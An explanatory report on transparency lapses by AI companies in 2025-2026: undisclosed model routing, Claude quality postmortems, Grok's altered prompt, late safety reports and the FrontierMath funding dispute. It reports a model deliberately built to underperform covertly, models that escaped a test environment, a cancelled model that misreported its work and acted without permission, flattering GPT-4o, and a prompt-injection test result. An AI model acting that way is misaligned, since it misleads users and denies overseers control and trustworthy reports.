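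Seven weeks later, users found that ChatGPT was switching models without notice. On 27 September, someone posted technical data on X showing that some messages to GPT-4o and other models were being sent to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had never documented. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's account, gives the sequence of events. The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" for sensitive and emotional topics. The system routed each message separately, and ChatGPT would name the model in use if the user asked.

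OpenAI had described such routing in a blog post on 2 September, but as a measure for moments of "acute distress", and The Decoder noted that Turley's description was much wider. Readers of the post could not have known that the test had begun or that it covered ordinary emotional conversations. ChatGPT named the model only when asked, which did little to inform users who had no reason to ask. Paying subscribers were especially angry because they had selected a particular model and could not turn the routing off. One called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

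OpenAI later made at least some of the switches visible. By October, a user on its forum had quoted help text about a note beginning "Used GPT-5" that sometimes appeared under a reply (*Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025)). This was much closer to what Altman had promised in August.

In February 2026, as in September, OpenAI started switching models before most of the people affected could see it. When a request to GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, looked like risky cybersecurity work, OpenAI sent it to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page disclosed this, but at first only a test version of the Codex program told users when it happened. OpenAI said that other versions would follow within days. On the forum Hacker News, a programmer posted a log from 12 February in which GPT-5.2 had answered in place of the newer model (*Ask HN*).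 Someone in the discussion whom OpenAI had verified for security work complained that their requests were still being rerouted.

OpenAI was more open about planned updates and retirements. In its release notes for February 2026, it announced a style change to GPT-5.2 Instant and told users what they should notice. Three days later it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time with notice ("as previously announced"). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 28 May 2026 described a style change to GPT-5.5 Instant and warned that the model would lose canvas, a writing and coding feature.

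OpenAI has announced several changes to the models themselves, as it promised in May 2025, but has twice been late to tell users that it was replacing one model with another. Users get different answers whether a model is updated or their messages are routed to another one, though OpenAI might argue that routing isn't a model update. The release notes can't show whether the company made other, unannounced changes.

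### Claude's quality problems in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two postmortems after long periods in which users complained that Claude had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* appeared on 17 September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* appeared in April 2026 and dealt mainly with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Each traced the complaints to three separate causes.

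| Began | Fixed or reversed | What happened | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers |
| 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Some servers had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
| 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | New code for choosing each next word set off a hidden software bug | Occasional bad choices of words |
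| 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium | Less intelligent work |
| 26 March 2026 | 10 April | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 16 April 2026 | 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies | Worse code |

Users began to complain in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. It first told the public about the Sonnet 4 fault on 9 September, a reporting lag of 35 days. Its notice, *Model output quality* (2025), said that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests and that Anthropic never made its models worse on purpose. One blogger responded, "No, we weren't imagining it," in a post titled *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025).

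The postmortem eight days later described a more serious problem. The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. After one request went to a wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people were affected much more often than average. "A small percentage" of requests may still have been accurate for the whole period, but it gave readers little idea of how many people the bug had affected.

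Anthropic was frank about why it had been slow. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different systems, which made the complaints look random. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. Willison welcomed the detail but thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered.

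Much of this happened again within six months. Anthropic began looking into new complaints in early March 2026, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. In both years it wrote that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) stressed that the model's weights had not changed. The tests promised in 2025 may have worked as intended, since Anthropic could quickly rule out a fault in how it served the model. The new faults were in the software around the model. Staff were also slow to notice the reasoning bug because other experiments in their builds of Claude Code hid it.

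Anthropic made the 4 March change deliberately. Its own tests had shown slightly less intelligent results at medium effort, and it accepted this to reduce long waits and help customers stay within their usage limits. It explained the new default in a message inside Claude Code and let users switch back, so the downgrade was not secret. But Anthropic's statement in the same postmortem that "we never intentionally degrade our models" is consistent with this change only if read generously.

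Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more widely, to have more staff use the same version as the public, and to explain product decisions through a new account on X. A wider round of tests had found that the limit on reply length lowered scores on one test by 3%. Anthropic had missed this in several weeks of testing before release, which suggests how hard such a change is for an individual user to detect. After reading the postmortem, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

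### Grok's "unauthorized modification"

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to the statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process.

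xAI answered faster than Anthropic had, but in much less detail. It did not publish the altered instruction, name the person responsible or explain how the change had got past review. VentureBeat could not tell whether the cause was a political stunt, an employee with a grievance or an experiment that went wrong.

This was also xAI's second such explanation in three months. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that said Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump had spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. If both accounts are true, staff could still get around xAI's review process in May, even though the February incident had shown the danger. Soon after the May incident, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's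 death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was to blame.

xAI promised stricter review, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a record of changes. Publication was the most useful of these to outsiders, who could now look for political instructions themselves. They still had to trust that the published prompt was the one in use, and a prompt reveals nothing about changes to the weights. It is also unclear how long xAI kept the practice up. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had stopped by then or he did not think that its publication counted.

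### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, less than seven weeks after writing that it never intentionally degraded its models. In one passage of the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", such as building systems to train large language models, and that users would not see when this happened. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, or using a slightly retrained version. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was that other developers might use Claude to build dangerous systems faster, without adequate safeguards.

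The launch announcement did not mention this policy. It listed safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model, and said that users would always be told when one of these safeguards sent their request to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post by a safety researcher, called the omission "quite misleading". Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but in a place where few customers would look, and it had not planned to disclose individual uses of it.

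Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed its decision within two days. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. In a longer statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be broader and will flag more innocent requests. It had chosen a hidden safeguard to release the model quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic also added a note about the earlier safeguards to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026).

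A hidden safeguard also affects users whose requests it never touches, which the engineering argument, though reasonable, leaves out. Even if the safeguard affects only one request in 3,000, anyone working near the forbidden subject has to wonder whether it caused each poor answer. The safety researcher reported that hardly any of their friends in the field could tell whether their own work would trigger the limits, which made these friends very reluctant to use Fable 5. Users also can't report a false alarm they never see, so Anthropic would have lost the kind of complaints that had helped it improve earlier safeguards.

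### How safety researchers and ordinary users reacted

Nobody appears to have surveyed the two groups, and many people belong to both, but published reactions suggest that they differed most over ChatGPT's routing. Many experts welcomed it as a protection for people in distress, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, while some users felt OpenAI was treating adults like children. Complaints about Claude's quality came mainly from programmers paying for a tool that had stopped working well.

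The two groups' views were closer on GPT-4o's flattery. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, warned that training models to please people could make them dangerous (*OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*). The user who complained on OpenAI's forum raised much the same worry, calling the flattery manipulation.

Safety researchers had their own reason to object to Fable 5. Many of them study whether an AI system might pretend to help while secretly holding back, and Anthropic had deliberately built a model that did this. Some critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction itself. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to block cybersecurity and biology requests openly, and called the hidden limits the damaging part.

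Commentators mostly treated the GPT-4o update and the Claude faults as competence failures. Both companies gave a detailed technical cause that matched what users had seen, and neither had an obvious motive for making its main product worse in those ways. Anthropic also published code that reproduced part of one bug. No outsider disproved the suspicion that Anthropic was saving money, but cost-cutting was a poor explanation for the Thai characters in English answers.

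xAI's account offered much less to check, and it blamed a dishonest act on one unnamed person while leaving the company responsible only for weak controls. The routing and the Fable 5 limits were deliberate, so the dispute there was over whether the companies had been honest about them. Anthropic apologised for the hidden limits as a "wrong tradeoff", the same words it had used in April about Claude Code's default effort. They suit a setting that users could see and change better than a limit designed so that users would not notice it.

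## Safety reports that came late or not at all

Researchers could object to the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic had published a system card on the day it released the model. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released at least one leading product without such a document. Reports on OpenAI's deep research tool and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks late. xAI took up to six weeks to report on Grok 4, and OpenAI decided not to publish a report on GPT-4.1.

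### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, several leading AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety tests, the model's main limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A model is in scope only if it is "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

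Companies made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists sixteen companies, including xAI, which had not joined the White House pledge. They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to be open with the public about how they did so, and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played. A company may withhold details if sharing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The promises apply to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

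Neither text gives a deadline for publishing a report, so a company could publish weeks after a release without breaking the literal terms. Nobody set up a way to check whether companies kept the White House commitments, either. Outsiders want the report at release because that is when people start using the model and the company's safeguards have to work. The report is also the main way to see whether a company followed its own rules. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after adding safeguards.

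### What counts as a release

The texts don't define a release either, and companies often make a model available in stages. OpenAI offered deep research, which searches the web and writes long reports, to Pro subscribers first. Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", then "preview", and only later called it final. If a company counts a late stage as the release, it can claim that its safety report came out without delay.

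The table below counts from the first day customers or the public could use the model. This is strict, but it matches the risk, because people can misuse a model whether or not the company calls it a preview.

| Company and model | First use by customers or the public | Safety report | Reporting lag | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | It would publish when it widened access |
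| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No report | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 at the latest | Up to 42 days | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 days | Not needed |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | No report | Probably that the Thinking card covered it |
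| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 days | Not needed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days | Not needed |

The figure for Grok 4 is an upper limit because xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives only the date of its last update, so an earlier version may have existed. GPT-6 Astra had no lag even by the strict count. OpenAI published its system card the same day it first gave customers the model, through a programme called Daybreak, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

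### How the companies explained the gaps

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the tool on 2 February without a system card. The next day OpenAI added a note, reproduced in the post *OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT*, saying it had rated the underlying model "Medium" risk and would publish a card when it extended access from Pro subscribers to those on the cheaper Plus plan. It published the card before the end of the month. An online petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked whether the company was assuming that Pro users posed no risk. The White House text does not exempt products sold only through expensive subscriptions, and a product anyone can buy is public in the ordinary sense.

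OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published three weeks after the tool's Pro launch, describes risks and test results that readers hadn't been able to see. Websites can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack a tool that reads them. In one small test with images, such an attack succeeded in 5 of 27 attempts before OpenAI added its safeguards and in 1 of 38 afterwards. One outside tester had used the tool to find the online channels of a group known for promoting violence. OpenAI wrote that it had done its safety testing before the Pro launch and more testing before the wider release. If so, the delay didn't expose Pro users to an untested product, but they had only OpenAI's word for that until the card came out.

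Google's explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, says in its timeline *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that anyone could use the model for free from 25 March. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. Yet Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google also claimed the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That claim placed the model within the scope of the White House pledge, which does not exempt experiments. Google could have argued that the pledge has no deadline. Instead, a spokesperson said that a report was "forthcoming" and later called any suggestion of a broken commitment "inaccurate".

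PauseAI made a more precise charge about outside testing. Reporters had asked Google whether the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the model, and Google didn't answer. Its first model card did not mention outside testers, and a revision on 28 April mentioned some without naming them. The Seoul pledge's wording, "explain how, if at all", would have allowed Google to reply that no government had taken part, but it is hard to read it as allowing a company to ignore the question.

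OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model", according to an excerpt on the news site AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, including two it released that week, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The White House pledge covers only models more powerful than the existing frontier, and the Seoul pledge covers only those that at least match it. GPT-4.1 was therefore probably outside both.

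OpenAI's promises to publish safety reports were flawed because they depended on a model's rank and ignored how dangerous it was. OpenAI's tests of the older GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have held the model back. GPT-4.1 was more capable, and without a system card outsiders could not tell whether it had crossed that level. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a firm that attacks AI systems to find their flaws, had tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse. Such work promotes SplxAI's business, and weak safeguards are different from dangerous abilities, but a system card would normally have covered both. CyberScoop also noted that OpenAI had published reports on earlier models of this kind, so leaving one out broke with a practice that readers relied on, even though it did not break OpenAI's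 formal promises.

xAI offered no defence. It presented Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025 as the best model on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), so by its own account the model was at the frontier. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company had not answered when asked whether a system card existed. The Seoul pledge allows a company to withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive, but xAI did not claim that these were. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that it had done no safety testing. He said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

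The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 began when Parv Mahajan and a co-author accidentally spent $6,000 testing the Pro version of an earlier model, GPT-5.2, on biology tasks. They had meant to test the cheaper Thinking version. The Pro version did surprisingly well, but when they tried to check the result against OpenAI's own figures, they found that it had no system card. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026; SOTA means "state of the art"), they reported that GPT-5.4 Pro lacked one too, although it was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 83.3%, compared with 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

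A commenter corrected Mahajan and his co-author on two points. OpenAI had done the same since o3-pro, and a Pro model is probably the ordinary model run several times, with extra software that picks the best answer. On that view, the Pro version is safe if the ordinary model is, so one card is enough. The two amended the post but still recommended that a small independent team test every major model released without a substantial system card.

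The wording of the promises supports them, because both the White House and the Seoul texts refer to models *or systems*. OpenAI's past practice supports them too. It had run its biology tests separately on GPT-5 Pro, because running a model many times in parallel can raise its scores and the ordinary version was already close to OpenAI's "High" threshold. Mahajan and his co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro could cause a catastrophe, but they complained that outsiders tracking the growth of dangerous abilities had lost a measurement of the strongest system.

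### Critics in Parliament and at rival companies

In August 2025, PauseAI published an open letter to Google DeepMind signed by 60 UK parliamentarians. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they called the late model card a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers of each release and give the dates of their tests.

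Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". This answered the question it had avoided in April, but Google also confirmed to TIME that the institute had no access before the release. The Seoul text requires outside testing only "as appropriate", so late access was not clearly a breach. But it makes Google's silence in April look worse, since an honest answer would have been that the institute had not seen the model when it was released. Google's statement did not offer the timetable the letter requested.

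Some people in the safety community thought Google was an odd target because Meta and xAI published less about their tests. The choice makes more sense for UK parliamentarians, since the UK had co-hosted the Seoul summit and Google DeepMind is based in London. Lord Browne of Ladyton, one of the signatories, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

xAI's critics included researchers at competing companies. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release of Grok 4 without a report "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek customarily published system cards, according to Futurism. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* quoted him as saying that he had not wanted to comment on Grok's safety because he worked for a competitor.

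Barak and Marks both worked for companies that stood to gain if customers thought badly of xAI, and Barak's employer had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 only three months earlier. But anyone could check their central claim, that xAI had published no safety report. Marks also raised questions that outsiders couldn't answer about which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

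### Why silence is hard to interpret

In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should read a seller's silence as bad news. In their models, the seller knows how good its product is and can withhold this information but cannot lie about it. Suppose an AI model's safety can be scored from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and every company has tested its model. If buyers assume that silent companies average 50, every company above 50 gains by publishing. The companies that stay silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This repeats until every company has published, except perhaps those that scored 0, even though no law requires it.

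Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if buyers do not know whether a result exists. Suppose half the companies have no test result and cannot prove it. A silent company may be untested, with an expected score of 50, or it may be hiding a low score. A tested company publishes only if its score is higher than buyers would assume if it stayed silent.

To find the cutoff, let *q* be the share of companies without a result, and *c* the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, below which tested companies stay silent. The silent companies are the untested ones, a share *q* with an average score of 1/2, and the low scorers, a share (1 − *q*)*c* with an average of *c*/2. A company at the cutoff is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so *c* must equal the average score of all silent companies, which gives *c* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). When half the companies are untested, the cutoff on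 the 100-point scale is about 41, so a company that scored 30 does better by staying silent.

| Companies that have a test result | Scores that stay hidden | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None | None |
| 99% | Below 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | Below 24 | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 71% | 29% |

A company with bad results benefits from even a little doubt about whether it has any results. If only one company in a hundred has none, one in ten stays silent, and nine-tenths of the silent companies are withholding bad results.

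By this reasoning, Hendrycks made xAI's silence look worse when he said the tests existed. Google likewise made its own silence look worse on 2 April 2025, when it said it had tested Gemini before release. But a company that admits to having results can still say it is writing them up, an excuse that a fixed publication date would remove. Without such a date, outsiders can't tell for the first few weeks whether a company has alarming results or is just slow to write its report.

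In Dye's model, a seller that hasn't tested has done nothing wrong, but AI companies have promised to test, so one that deployed an untested frontier model would have broken the Seoul commitments. When Google's six-page card finally appeared, Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, suggested two explanations for how little it contained, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the final release. The first would have been a reason to withdraw the model and the second a reason to demand the results, but outsiders couldn't tell which applied.

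The economists' models also assume that buyers care what companies disclose and that publishing has no drawbacks. Most people who choose a chatbot have probably never opened a system card, so a company loses few sales by not publishing one. Some results, such as details of how a model helped with a biological weapon, are dangerous to publish. For these reasons, companies would sometimes withhold results even if everyone knew which tests they had run.

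A company can also hide test results by leaving them out of a published report. A reader who sees ten results cannot tell whether the company ran an eleventh test. If the company committed in advance to a list of tests, the reader can see which results are missing.

### Whether later reports came sooner and contained more

xAI became faster after Grok 4. It released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the same date. The card reports tests of how easily people could abuse the model, of worrying tendencies in its behaviour, and of knowledge that could help both legitimate and harmful work. xAI ran the first two groups of tests with the same system prompt that its customers' version used, which makes the results more relevant to real use.

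In August 2025, xAI adopted a safety framework that allowed its models to give dishonest answers at most 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a card that reported a rate of 71.9%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, criticized the company for not acknowledging the violation. xAI argued that the result mattered little because few people would use a programming tool as a general assistant. Readers could at least judge that argument against the published rate, which they could not have done in July.

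xAI's cards in 2026 are less encouraging. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses the internal refusal test from the Grok 4 card. Reusing a test lets readers compare models, but a company can also get better at a familiar test without making its model much safer. In the card for Grok 4.5, xAI wrote that the document's main purpose was to detail the model's capabilities. The card for Grok 4.6 includes a promise that xAI will never "silently downgrade intelligence", which reads like advertising aimed at competitors that had done so.

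Google's reports grew longer. It published a fuller account of Gemini 2.5 in late June 2025, about three months after the public first got access to the model. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed. It found that DeepSeek had reported no tests of R1 for these risks. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a model card and a separate report assessing the model against the company's safety framework.

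It is unclear whether Google also became faster at publishing reports, and its frequent releases make delays matter more. Shao (2026) reported in September that Google had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, the latest only three weeks after the one before. A report as late as the first one on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have appeared after the next model was out. Google said in 2025 that it would publish a full safety report "once per model family". Bankston warned that versions of a model adapted for particular tasks can behave very differently from the original, and one report per family could miss those differences.

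Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta later published a Safety & Preparedness Report for a newer model, Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines that report among others, proposes a better measure than length, namely whether a reader can follow the company's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk.

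OpenAI released its main 2026 reports with the models, apart from the missing Pro cards. It had also launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for updating test results after release, in response to claims that it did not take safety seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records substantial revisions made six days after publication, including an added warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. A reader who compared only publication dates would miss this improvement, because the original card came out with the model.

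The same card also had a gap, which outsiders could identify because OpenAI had said in advance what it would report. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control over the model. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with California's law, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It also said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

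OpenAI did rate Astra under the older framework, at the highest level for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project said that this framework has no rating for loss of control, so it cannot fill that gap. Outsiders most wanted to see that rating because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

Two weeks after the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI announced that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued with tasks without asking permission (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Dye's model would predict silence here, since outsiders had no way to learn of these results and OpenAI could have said the model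 was delayed. But the disclosure made a costly decision look responsible, and it could not hurt sales of a model that OpenAI would not be selling. xAI had less to gain when it published the failed honesty test for Grok Code Fast 1, because it was releasing that model to customers.

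## Undisclosed funding and special versions behind benchmark results

Outsiders trust a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, more than a system card when someone independent builds or runs the benchmark. In two cases between December 2024 and April 2025, the public learned only afterwards how a company had obtained a high score. OpenAI had paid for the mathematics test on which its o3 model set a record, and the company had most of the answers. Meta had reached second place on a popular leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 that the public could not download.

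### A secret test and its owner

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, introduced its FrontierMath test on 8 November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of new problems that Epoch developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Each problem typically takes a specialist hours or days. A program can check each answer, and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing it. None of the six leading models Epoch tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

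Such a test works only if the models have not already seen the answers. Epoch accepted only unpublished problems. It also had contractors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or write them up in online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the LessWrong post that later started the controversy. Ars Technica reported that the problems stayed unpublished so that AI companies could not train against them. But OpenAI had commissioned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

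On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%. The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper with a new footnote. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes it: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Epoch did not say in the footnote who owned the problems or who could see them, and few people noticed the footnote for about four weeks.

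### What the mathematicians knew

In the LessWrong post, published in January 2025, an Epoch contractor known as Meemi complained that many of the people writing problems had never heard of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied in the comments that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing both the source of the money and OpenAI's access. He wrote "We own this error" and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

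Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

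The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence. Epoch said it had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu said it had told some of them, without naming the company, but not systematically. Once it had permission to name OpenAI, Epoch published a line thanking the company but didn't mention OpenAI's access to the benchmark, which mattered more.

Epoch paid independent mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath* cites a report by mathematician Carina Hong that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Another contributor, commenting on the *Some lessons* post, recalled that "reading between the lines" it had been clear there was an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the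 obvious candidate. This mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and still thought that staying had been right.

Some contributors would probably have refused if they had known, because they worried about AI and did not want to help a company build it. Meemi added that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would ask from OpenAI. These contributors had a grievance even if OpenAI never misused the problems.

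### The verbal promise and the held-out problems

Besiroglu offered reassurance that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems and that Epoch had a held-out set it could use to check OpenAI's scores.

One commenter replied, "Get that agreement in writing", and another offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the test doubted that a written agreement would help much, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI complied and developers sometimes train on test data without noticing. The first commenter still thought it worth having, because OpenAI would face a greater legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that the company had broken the agreement.

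A more serious objection was that the promise covered only training. A team with ten candidate versions of a model could run them all on the problems, keep the one that scores best, and repeat this with the next ten. The model would never train on the answers, but the problems would still have influenced its development. A rival that gets a single score from Epoch for each finished model can't do this. Several commenters worried about this more than outright cheating, because it would speed up the kind of AI development they feared. Others thought the advantage was small, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems.

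Meyer (2025) covered the dispute for Fortune on 21 January in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, whose title quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, on OpenAI's presentation of o3. OpenAI had not yet answered a question about its use of the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI then wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Meemi, who had passed on a rumour that OpenAI used the problems for validation, accepted that the rumour was wrong if McAleese was right. The dates favour McAleese's account, since one commenter noted that work on the problems had begun only around September, which left little time for them to influence a model announced in December.

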